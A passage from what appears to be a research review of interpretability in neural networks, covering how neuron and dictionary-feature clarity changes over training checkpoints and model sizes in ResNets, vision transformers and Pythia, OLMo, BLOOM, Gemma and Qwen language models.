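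A comparison by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, seems to suggest the opposite. They measured a neuron's clarity by how similar the image patches that activate it most are to one another. Of two published versions of ResNet-50, the one with more extensive training was more accurate and had clearer neurons. For example, it had a separate feature for the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the other version used one mop-like feature to recognise both Komondors and mops. However, the two versions may differ in more than the length of their training, so this comparison can't isolate its effect.

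### Neurons or dictionary directions

All these scores describe individual units. If a network stores its features along directions that combine many neurons, it could look hard to interpret even though the features are easy to recognise. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) tested this with 16,835 responses from 481 participants.

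They chose 80 neurons in ResNet50 and 80 in VGG16, an older convolutional network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned a dictionary of ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each activation by adding directions, never subtracting them. They then picked the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images. One group of participants took the prediction test for the neurons, and another took it for these directions.

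The first experiment showed that participants could rule out an image without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can rule out the new image that contains a monkey. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories.

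| Network | Version of the test | Neurons, % correct | Dictionary directions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | original | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50 | matched categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | matched categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did better with dictionary directions than with neurons in all three experiments. The neurons of VGG16 and ResNet50 did not differ significantly in interpretability, but ResNet50's dictionary directions were easier to interpret by 3.6 percentage points. ResNet50 is also the more accurate classifier. The machine score for neurons, however, was higher for VGG16 (0.89) than for ResNet50 (0.87).

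Colin and colleagues attribute the hidden difference to stronger superposition in ResNet50. As evidence, they measured how closely each dictionary direction lines up with a single neuron, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all neurons) to 1 (exactly one neuron), and found an average of 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. But a rotated code without superposition would also have a low value. ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, which Bau and colleagues suspected of causing such rotations, so the measurement does not distinguish between ResNet50 storing more features than it has neurons and its features just being rotated further from individual neurons.

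The experiments are good evidence that comparing only neurons can mislead. They are much weaker evidence about accuracy and interpretability in general, because they cover only two networks. The dictionaries were also small, were learned from images that activate a particular neuron, and may not represent the whole layer. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their machine score to two types of sparse autoencoder, they found no systematic improvement over the original units.

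### A different test with larger dictionaries

The shortcut also affects comparisons between networks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original test but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, these networks scored about 83 and 80 percent, respectively. Relative to the new baselines, the transformer scores higher, with a gain of roughly 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

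The researchers then designed tests in which participants saw examples of a feature and, instead of choosing between two images, either clicked where they expected the feature in a new image or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and four were foundation models, which learn from large datasets for use in many tasks. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

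On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the larger of the two supervised networks scored 86. The four foundation models, which are about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. They were also worse on both measures of how well people could describe the features. Classification accuracy had no significant correlation with interpretability across the six networks, but a sample that small can reveal only a strong relationship. Features were easier to interpret when they were active in a small, well-defined part of the image.

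A dictionary therefore doesn't always make the more capable network look more interpretable. If superposition were the only problem, good dictionaries should have removed most of the gap. Some of the foundation models' features seem hard to recognise even after the autoencoder has separated them, although the autoencoder's own errors may contribute.

### Explanations for the decline

Growing superposition could plausibly explain the fall in interpretability in the ResNet-50 run. A network that has seen each image only once has probably learned few features. As it learns more while its width stays the same, more of them have to share neurons. This explanation also fits the low-scoring units that distinguish one network from another and the higher scores of wide layers. But the run tracked only neurons, so its results can't show whether more features came to share each neuron or individual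 features became harder to recognise.

Zimmermann and colleagues favour the second possibility. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and basic shapes, because these improve its predictions fastest, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The units whose scores fell most seemed to fit this pattern when the researchers looked at the units' images.

The effect on the score depends on the kind of complexity. If a unit becomes more specific by responding to only one breed of dog, the images that activate it most strongly will look more alike, so its score should rise. More specific features can lower the score only if they occur in images that otherwise look different, such as a particular joint or edge that appears on many kinds of object.

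In that case, part of the decline could come from the test. DreamSim compares whole images, so it may miss a small detail that the images share. It agrees closely with people, so large errors of this kind are unlikely in finished networks, but the researchers did not check the agreement at early checkpoints. The human test could also favour early networks, because people may find it easier to sort images by colour than by a subtle shared detail.

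The untrained network's score supports this concern. Its units had learned nothing, yet they scored above chance because images that share a colour look alike. The results of Bau and colleagues also suggest that a high score early in training reflects simplicity. In their network, object detectors were only beginning to appear after about one pass through the data, which is when the machine score peaked in the ResNet-50. The timing is only suggestive because the networks and datasets differ.

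The decline is therefore fairly good evidence that a unit's most activating images become less alike, but weak evidence that superposition is the cause. To help separate the explanations, researchers could fit a dictionary to several checkpoints of the same run and give people the clicking test at each one. If superposition is the main cause, scores should fall for neurons but stay roughly level for dictionary directions. If the features themselves become more complex, both sets of scores should fall.

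## Language models: how features change between checkpoints

Researchers have fitted shared dictionaries to successive checkpoints of language models. Much of this work uses three families of open models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Their developers published copies saved during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. The OLMo models trained for much longer, and BLOOM learned from text in many languages.

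### Tracking a feature through training

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* follows features in the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, across 32 checkpoints. The length of a feature's direction again indicates how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint, because the crosscoder's loss includes a penalty that grows with the feature's activation multiplied by this length. If a checkpoint doesn't use a feature, the loss is lowest when the feature's direction at that checkpoint has almost zero length.

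Some features exist before training, when the weights are still random. They respond to particular tokens, weaken and recover around step 128, and then slowly fade. Most other features begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. Some appear abruptly and others gradually, but most persist and are present at more than 60 percent of the 32 checkpoints. The maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000 is 66 percent, because only 21 checkpoints come from that step or later.

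Lasting features change direction during training. Around step 1,000, most features turn so sharply that their new directions are nearly perpendicular to their old ones. They then rotate more slowly, and their final directions resemble the ones they had just after the turn.

More complex features tend to appear later. Features that respond to the previous token appear mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text, appear mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model also rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rated complexity.

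Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that represent particular subject categories. They report that these features emerge at clear thresholds in both training time and model size.

### From word pieces to grammar

A feature can be present without affecting what the model does. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore measured how much each feature helps a model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. It studied models with about one billion parameters from all three families, using checkpoints from around the times when accuracy or activations changed most. In Pythia, accuracy on the agreement tests rose from about 50 percent (chance) to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

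For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature's activation were zero. If *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are the effects at three checkpoints, the feature's score at the first is

|*E*₁| / (|*E*₁| + |*E*₂| + |*E*₃|).

The three scores add up to 1 and show when the feature matters most, but not whether it helps, because the formula ignores the sign of the effect. The table gives some examples from Pythia.

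| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| multi-word nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
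| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the features with the largest effects often detect specific word pieces or have no clear meaning. Later in training, they more often detect grammatical classes. The multi-word noun feature matters only at the middle checkpoint, and the "man" feature loses its influence and then regains it, so the features do not become steadily more abstract. New features keep gaining influence after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy on the task hardly changes.

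Bayazit and colleagues also note that features from very early checkpoints are generally harder for people to interpret. But in the ResNet-50 run, units were easiest to recognise after the first epoch. These results are compatible because the first concerns dictionary features and the second concerns individual neurons. Dictionary features could become clearer during training even as more of them come to share each neuron. However, Bayazit and colleagues named the features by inspecting examples, which is subjective, and a dictionary may also describe very early checkpoints less well.

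BLOOM's features changed during training in a way that resembles the repair of a fractured representation. After 6 billion tokens, the model often had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages, such as one that detected the main verb only in English. Later checkpoints relied more on features that work across languages. Researchers counted how many of the ten most influential features for subject-verb number agreement each pair of languages shared. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at those two checkpoints.

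A crosscoder cannot establish that several features merged into one. It keeps one list of activations for all checkpoints, so if an English feature gradually extended to French, the crosscoder would have to represent the change as one feature fading while another grows. A real merger could therefore look the same as a new feature replacing old ones.

Even at the last checkpoint, Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi did share responded to punctuation or brackets. This separation may reflect differences in grammar rather than a failure of training to merge features. A Hindi verb can agree with its subject or its object, depending on the verb's aspect, so it is useful for a model to represent Hindi agreement differently.

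### When the fit makes features fade

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that the choice of checkpoints a dictionary has to describe can affect whether a feature appears to fade during training, and so whether it looks like evidence for a transient code.

They studied the output layer, the matrix Liu and colleagues used to look for superposition, which has one row for each token. Their crosscoder rebuilds these rows, rather than activations, at 32 checkpoints. They classed a feature as early-decaying if it was strong near the beginning of training, peaked early and was clearly weaker near the end. In Pythia-1B, 24.1 percent of the features met this description.

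They then fitted a second dictionary to the same model, using 32 checkpoints from step 256 onwards. Only 0.02 percent of its features were early-decaying. When He and colleagues examined the original dictionary's features only from step 256 onwards, 25.4 percent still counted as early-decaying, so the low figure can't be explained by early features having already faded by that step. The fading seen after step 256 therefore depends on including checkpoints near initialisation in the fit.

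A likely reason is that the rows start out random. When a dictionary is fitted to these random rows, some of its features describe them, and those features weaken as training replaces the random values. A dictionary fitted without the starting rows can describe what remains of them as part of other features. Both dictionaries are valid descriptions of the same weights, so the 24.1 percent figure does not mean that a quarter of the output layer's features were temporary. In the second dictionary, 91 percent of the features were strongest at the first checkpoint, but none of these fell below half of its peak.

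The result is relevant to the fading features in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, because that paper's crosscoder also included step 0. That crosscoder was fitted to activations instead of output weights, so the effect may be smaller or absent. Refitting it without the earliest checkpoints would help to settle this. The shift from word pieces to grammar is less likely to be affected, because the main Pythia comparison by Bayazit and colleagues starts at 1 billion tokens (about step 500), well after initialisation.

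The evidence for the early turning point is also stronger than the evidence for the fading. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia models, and 20 of them showed the output layer reorganising most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Measurements without a dictionary showed the largest movement just before this. In Pythia-160M, simple classifiers could recognise all 35 tested categories of word meaning, such as nouns for animals, from the rows by step 1,000.

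A feature can seem to arrive later than it does because the output layer develops late. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost without error, but the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. A score based on the model's output, like the one Bayazit and colleagues used, will miss a feature that the output layer cannot yet use.

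He and colleagues also trained small models with different learning rates for the output layer. The median feature peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 at the normal rate, and step 32 at four times the normal rate. The final losses were nearly the same, so the timing of these features depends partly on the training settings. The experiment used only one run per setting, and the output layer held about 42 percent of each small model's parameters, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B.

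### Expansion and compression

Another group of studies avoids dictionaries altogether and measures the shape of the activation space. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, collected the hidden state at the last token of many texts and calculated how much the states vary along each principal direction. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along direction *i*, the effective rank is

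exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

If the variance is spread equally over *k* directions, the effective rank is *k*. If two directions hold 90 and 10 percent of the variance, the effective rank is 1.38, because the second direction contributes little.

In both Pythia and OLMo-2 models, the effective rank went through three phases. It collapsed during warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising, and the early models produced repetitive text that ignored the context. It then grew two- to threefold before shrinking as variance concentrated in the dominant directions. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in intermediate layers and suggest that longer training may produce further rounds of expansion and compression.

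During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the statistics of short word sequences in the training text. This match peaked near the end of the phase and then levelled off or declined slightly. Most of the improvement on a set of trivia questions came during the compression. Li and colleagues compare this with grokking but describe their findings as mainly correlational. Unlike the modular-addition network, the models did not clearly discard what they had memorised.

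After compression, the useful information was also spread across many directions. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance in Pythia-1B cut accuracy on a science test from 83.8 to 22.5 percent. Accuracy was 84.9 percent when only those ten were removed. Anyone interpreting the model would still have to account for many directions with little variance.

### Coarse categories overshoot

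To examine what the variance represents, *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) groups hidden states by the next token, then groups similar tokens into ten broad categories. Part of the variance lies between categories, part between tokens within a category, and the rest between contexts for the same token.

In the Pythia models, the share between categories started at about 3 percent and rose abruptly between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15 to 21 percent within about the first 500 steps, then fell to around 6 percent by steps 4,000 to 32,000. In four of the six model sizes it later recovered by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, rising from 6.5 to 11.4 percent in Pythia-160M, for example. Pythia-1B was an exception, ending at 4.6 percent, and Abrahao does not know why. The study leaves out Pythia-2.8B because the loading software returned the final model for all eight checkpoints, which made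 its trajectory look flat.

Abrahao tested the pattern on another model family by applying four criteria, fixed in advance, to OLMo-2-1B. The model met three of them. The category share was 20.1 percent at 1 billion tokens, 8.3 percent at 21 billion, 12.4 percent at 1.3 trillion and 10.8 percent at 4 trillion. The fourth criterion concerned how tightly the categories cluster, which changed in the expected direction but too little to pass.

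The categories' share of the variance can fall because the variation between contexts grows, so a smaller share does not mean that the model has lost the categories. A category can be easy to identify even if it accounts for little of the total variance. In the output layer of Pythia-160M, classifiers trained by He and colleagues recognised categories of word meaning best late in the model's training, with a median accuracy of 87 percent at the final checkpoint. The output rows and the hidden states are different objects, but the comparison shows why variance alone is a poor guide to what a person could read from a network.

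Abrahao argues that the variation within categories stores information about context, and proves a lower bound for the case of two words. Let *q* be the average probability of the first word, *I* the information that the context provides about which word comes next, and *R* an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two words' output rows. The average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean must then be at least

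16*q*(1 − *q*)*I* / *R*².

If both words are equally likely on average, the bound is 4*I*/*R*². A model that uses context to choose between the words therefore cannot give every context the same hidden state. Some of the spread that makes categories look less tidy is necessary for the task, so we should not expect further training to remove it. This supports the view that this part of the variation is optimal rather than an artifact of training, but it does not show whether features overlap. The bound also does not explain why the category share partly recovers. Abrahao considers the recovery consistent with the theory but did not test its cause experimentally.

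### Compression and overlap

Effective rank measures how variance is distributed, not how many features produce it, so it cannot establish that features separate during expansion or are packed together during compression.

In two dimensions, for example, two independent, perpendicular features with equal variance have an effective rank of 2. Three independent features with equal variance, spaced 120 degrees apart, also have an effective rank of 2, but they overlap. If one of the two perpendicular features has nine times the variance of the other, the effective rank falls to 1.38 without any overlap. A model could therefore compress its space just by using some features more strongly than others.

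Li and colleagues' explanation for the phases suggests a connection between compression and shared directions, but only under certain conditions. They analysed a simple linear model that learns to predict classes, using the same type of loss as language models. The model first separates the frequent classes. When it later learns the rare ones, it reuses the directions that are already dominant, and the effective rank falls. In this model, compression means that more classes share the same directions.

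Compression occurred only when the model had fewer dimensions than classes and some classes were more frequent than others. When all classes were equally frequent, they still overlapped because the model had too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular, but the compression disappeared. It also disappeared when squared error replaced the usual loss. The reconstruction models use squared error, so their results may not predict how a language model's geometry changes during training.

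The crosscoder results do not settle the matter either. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition. An increase in recognisable features in a space of fixed width would suggest more crowding, but researchers choose a fixed size for a crosscoder's dictionary. If late features replace early ones, the number in use at any one time may barely change.

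### Overlap and the speed of learning

Overlap could also affect how quickly a network learns. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, using a "teacher" that multiplies the *i*-th of 1,024 features by 1/*i*^*b* and a "student" that learns to reproduce the result. The *i*-th feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^*a*.

If the student has a separate dimension for every feature, it learns each one independently. The remaining error in its multiplier for feature *i* shrinks in proportion to e^(−*ct*/*i*^*a*), where *t* is the training time and *c* is a constant. Rare features therefore take much longer. With *a* = 1.1, the hundredth feature needs about 158 times as long as the first. For most of training, the loss comes from the features that the student has not yet reached, and it falls roughly as

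1/*t*^((*a* + 2*b* − 1)/*a*).

With *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0, the exponent is 0.09, so doubling the training time lowers the loss by only about 6 percent.

Chen and colleagues created superposition by compressing the features into fewer dimensions with a fixed random projection. The student then learned all the features at similar rates, because each of its dimensions mixed frequent and rare ones. In the middle of training, the exponent was close to 1 for every combination of *a* and *b* they tried, so doubling the training time would roughly halve the loss that training could still remove.

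The student with overlap eventually falls behind the full-width student because it lacks the dimensions to reproduce every feature exactly. Its loss levels off above zero, while the full-width student's loss keeps falling towards zero. The advantage of overlap also depends on the task. When *b* is one half, the formula for the student without overlap gives an exponent of 1 for any *a*, so overlap no longer improves the rate.

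This adds training time to the constraints under which a code might be optimal. A code with overlap could be the better choice only when the run is short. When Chen and colleagues compared students of different widths trained with the same amount of computation, the best width roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in that amount. Developers of large models also have limited computing budgets, so the code that gives the lowest loss within the budget may not be the one that would give the lowest loss with unlimited training.

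However, the experiment imposes the overlap through a fixed random projection, so the student cannot separate its features even if doing so would help. The results therefore do not show that training creates overlap because it speeds up learning. The compressed student also has a ReLU and adjustable biases, which the full-width student lacks, so overlap is not the only difference between them. Chen and colleagues report that the exponent of about 1 appears only when the student has both.

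Pythia also learns some features in sequence, unlike the student, which learns its features in parallel. Features for the previous token appear well before induction features, probably because induction depends on them. The student's task has no such dependence because each feature has its own target. A language model could learn many unrelated features in parallel and still have to learn features that depend on each other in sequence.

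To test the theory in a language model, researchers would need to know how much interference contributes to the loss at each checkpoint. No checkpoint study appears to have measured this directly. The angles between a crosscoder's directions give an indirect estimate of overlap, but that estimate may depend on the dictionary size and on which checkpoints were used to fit the crosscoder. Even an accurate estimate of overlap would not be enough to determine its effect on the loss, which also depends on how often the overlapping features are active together. Measuring that effect would require following the same features across checkpoints, removing the interference between them and recording the change in loss.

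## Language models: whether larger ones are harder to interpret

Comparing models of different sizes is harder than following one model through training, and researchers disagree about what to expect. The best-known picture is a curve by Chris Olah, which Evan Hubinger (2019) published in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. It shows interpretability starting high for weak models, dropping as models get stronger, rising to a peak near human-level performance and then declining again.

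### Olah's curve

The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because each input has one coefficient. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand. Hubinger reports Olah's explanation that these models lack the capacity to represent the concepts their task requires, so they rely on confused approximations. Models with more capacity can represent the real concepts, which are crisper. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.

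Olah expected the concepts in models beyond human level to stay crisp but become alien. In a comment on the post, he described them as extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them, but harder and harder to understand. Hubinger suspected that this last decline in interpretability happens because the human interpreter is unaided, and that a person assisted by AI systems might keep up.

The evidence for the rise in interpretability came from image classifiers, but the newer, more accurate ones that Zimmermann and colleagues tested were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post, also found the evidence weak, because people may recognise what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network computes it. He added that a simple concept can still be hard to find. People understand one another's concepts easily, but neuroscientists struggle to recover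 those concepts from the wiring of a brain.

*Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* quotes an exchange in which Neel Nanda objected that the curve has the wrong shape for language. Nanda noted that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's reply is that one-layer transformers might lie on the first, easy stretch of the curve and current large models in the valley. That is possible, but it makes the curve difficult to refute, because one can place any hard-to-interpret model in the valley.

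Olah later commented that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still saw a trend in image models. On handwritten digits, he found a model without a hidden layer easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer very hard. He thought large convolutional models were perhaps slightly easier than the single-hidden-layer model, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 easier still. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic.

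Olah offered several explanations besides limited capacity. Small models may overfit easy datasets, and overfitted features are very rare, which makes them ideal for superposition. Larger models may for some reason have less superposition, or the trend may be specific to vision models. He thought superposition was the main difficulty in language models because their features tend to be much sparser than those of vision models.

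Another commenter suggested changing the vertical axis. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. The amount of behaviour that people can explain might therefore grow with model size even as the share they can explain shrinks.

### Three meanings of "harder"

Part of the disagreement is about what "harder" means. A larger model could have less clear features, which people struggle to name even after isolating them. It could also have more features to find, or use a more complicated circuit for a single task. Olah's confused and alien concepts are about clarity, while Nanda's comparison is probably about the number of features and the complexity of circuits, since a one-layer model has no long chains of computation. A large model could have clearer features than a small one and still take far more work to understand.

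*SAIF* (2025), a study of how language models follow instructions, provides a little evidence on how clear features are in models of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders with the smallest available dictionaries found interpretable features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but almost none in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. A dictionary about four times larger worked well in Gemma-2-2B too, so the problem may have been the small dictionary rather than the model's features.

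Larger models probably have more features, but nobody has a full count for even one large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet and suggests that the full set is probably orders of magnitude larger. It also suggests that models spread single features over several layers, and that larger models do this more, because in a deep model it matters little whether the 17th or the 18th layer computes a feature.

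Even if a larger model represents more features, they do not necessarily overlap more, because the model also has more dimensions. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) suggests only as a hypothesis that superposition is worse in larger models. The prediction that interference falls as models get wider, however, assumes a fixed set of features.

The size of a circuit depends on the units counted. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits in Gemma-2-2B averaged 2,242 units when built from neurons and 226 when built from dictionary features, at the same settings. Both kinds were about equally necessary for their tasks and specific to them. Comparing circuit sizes between models therefore requires units that mean the same thing in each model.

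### Dedicated neurons and split neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an early comparison across model sizes, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a feature is present, and limited each probe to *k* neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 works well, the feature may have its own neuron. They lowered *k* from 256 to 1 for more than 100 features, including the programming language of a file and a person's occupation.

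On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this varied by feature. Some features, such as facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in models above a certain size. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size. For some of the simplest features of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that splitting explains some of the exceptions. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons in the larger model, which can make the feature seem more spread out even though each neuron has a more specific meaning.

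Even an easily interpreted neuron can matter less in a larger model. Setting a neuron for French to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8 percent. Doing the same in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, raised the loss by 0.2 percent. The larger model presumably has other neurons that carry similar information, so finding one of them explains less of how it processes French.

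The study also found apparent superposition in early layers, where many neurons responded to a variety of unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security", and adding their activations separated this phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers observed. Two different two-word phrases cannot end at the same position in a text, and the toy models predict that features that never occur together can share dimensions with no loss in performance. We therefore expect even a much larger model to keep some overlap of this kind.

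All seven models learned from the same data, so differences in data cannot explain the trends. The probe results are harder to interpret. A neuron that seems dedicated to one feature may also respond to something too rare to appear in the test. A probe may also need several neurons because the feature combines simpler features, even without superposition. For example, a model could recognise living female footballers from three neurons, each dedicated to one feature: being alive, being female or playing football.

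### Circuits and the design of attention

Attention layers move information between positions in a text, using several heads in parallel. Each head forms a query at the current position, compares it with keys from earlier positions and collects values from the positions whose keys match. Every head has its own keys and values in standard multi-head attention, while grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set.

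In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The models had to complete a sentence in which John gives something to Mary, after both names have appeared, continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recall facts such as the capital of France. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most damaging, and counted how many removals it took to destroy 80 percent of the performance.

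| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts known to all three models of the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(For the smallest Qwen model's recall of facts, Venkatesh reports one removal in one place and eight in another.)

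The differences between the families are much larger than those between sizes, and the counts do not rise steadily with size. The trend also depends on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it could reproduce, the count fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew.

In the two larger Qwen models, recalling facts depended almost entirely on the first attention layer. Removing that layer's heads reduced accuracy by 97 and 93 percent, compared with 36 percent in the smallest model. Venkatesh describes this as a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, though three sizes are too few to show how sudden it is.

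The comparison between families calls for caution, partly because a removal does not disrupt the same number of query heads in both. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts six query heads. On the repeated-sequence task, six removals could affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 heads removed from Pythia-1.4B. On fact recall, the gap between one removal and 50 is too wide for this difference to explain.

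Dependence on a single critical head also doesn't show that the circuit is simple. Every later layer depends on the first, so a first-layer head may supply something that many tasks need. In the two larger Qwen models, the names task depended on the first layer too. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they don't show whether the critical head is specific to these tasks. Knowing that the model needs this head doesn't explain how the model picks the right name.

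Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention. Training matched models with and without shared keys and values would isolate the effect of sharing them. The results also provide little evidence about overlap between features, because one head can carry many of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* predicts that many attention features are in superposition across heads, which counting heads would not reveal.

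### Neurons for semantic roles

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) studied neurons instead of heads. They trained four transformers on the same Wikipedia text, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters excluding embeddings, and tested whether the models could identify who did what to whom. They looked for neurons selective for one role, such as the agent (whoever performs the action) or the time of the action. Then they set those neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model on the task and measured its score for that role.

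Removing the agent neurons changed the agent score by −2.9, −1.9, +1.9 and +14.4 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. Removing the time neurons lowered the time score by 2.4 to 4.9 points at every size. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that the agent neurons help small models but interfere in larger ones, meaning that the larger models do better without them. Overlapping feature directions could cause this interference, but removing neurons before fine-tuning could also change what the model learns afterwards.

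The +14.4 figure comes from a single run, in which the score rose from 9.6 to 24.0 percent. Fine-tuned models of this size averaged 65.8 percent on the whole test set, so the model initially did very badly on this part of the test. It was also undertrained, because it was trained on about 103 million tokens, or fewer than two per parameter, while a common guideline recommends about 20.

Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia, with five runs per model and no retraining after the removal. The agent score fell by 9.4 points in the smaller GPT-2 model and by 0.8 in the larger one. In Pythia, it changed by −8.3, −1.5 and +0.5 points at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The 0.5-point gain has a standard deviation of 1.5, so it isn't evidence of interference. The larger models depended less on the neurons the method had selected. GPT-2 showed the opposite trend for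 time neurons, with a loss of 0.5 points in the smaller model and 3.9 in the larger.

The researchers also removed whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. On average, 2.3 of the 4 layers in the smallest model accounted for 80 percent of the total effect on the agent score, compared with 21.3 of 48 in the larger GPT-2 model. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards more distributed processing. The number of layers involved grows, but their share falls from 58 to 44 percent, so the larger model's processing is slightly more concentrated relative to its size.

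A feature could depend less on a few neurons because it has split, because the model has spare copies of it, or because it shares neurons with other features. Only the last would be superposition, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from the other two.

### Why compression hurts larger models more

Developers often compress a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or removing parts of it (pruning). In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) investigated why compression can do more damage to larger models. They used the same kind of two-name task as Venkatesh and focused on retrieval heads, which find the correct name earlier in the sentence and raise its score.

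When these heads lose some of their effect, the rest of the model partly compensates. Certain heads normally lower the score of a name that the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the retrieval signal weakens. Other heads and layers may also contribute more. Gupta and colleagues account for the loss as

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*.

*D* is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, and *H* is the loss that remains at the output. *R* is the reduction in suppression, *B* is the net extra contribution from the rest of the model, and *N* is a correction for the final rescaling of activations. All five refer to the gap between the correct name's score and the other name's, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

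Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, in the same order and for the same number of tokens. They damaged each model by a similar amount and measured how much of the loss reached the output. Before the damage, all six models preferred the correct name at least 99 percent of the time.

| Model | Retrieval heads | Direct contribution lost (*D*) | Loss at the output (*H*) | Main backup heads |
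|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 98 | 0.80 | −0.07 | 9 |
| Pythia-1B | 27 | 0.80 | −0.23 | 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 105 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 283 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 19 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 266 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32 |
| Pythia-12B | 389 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 34 |

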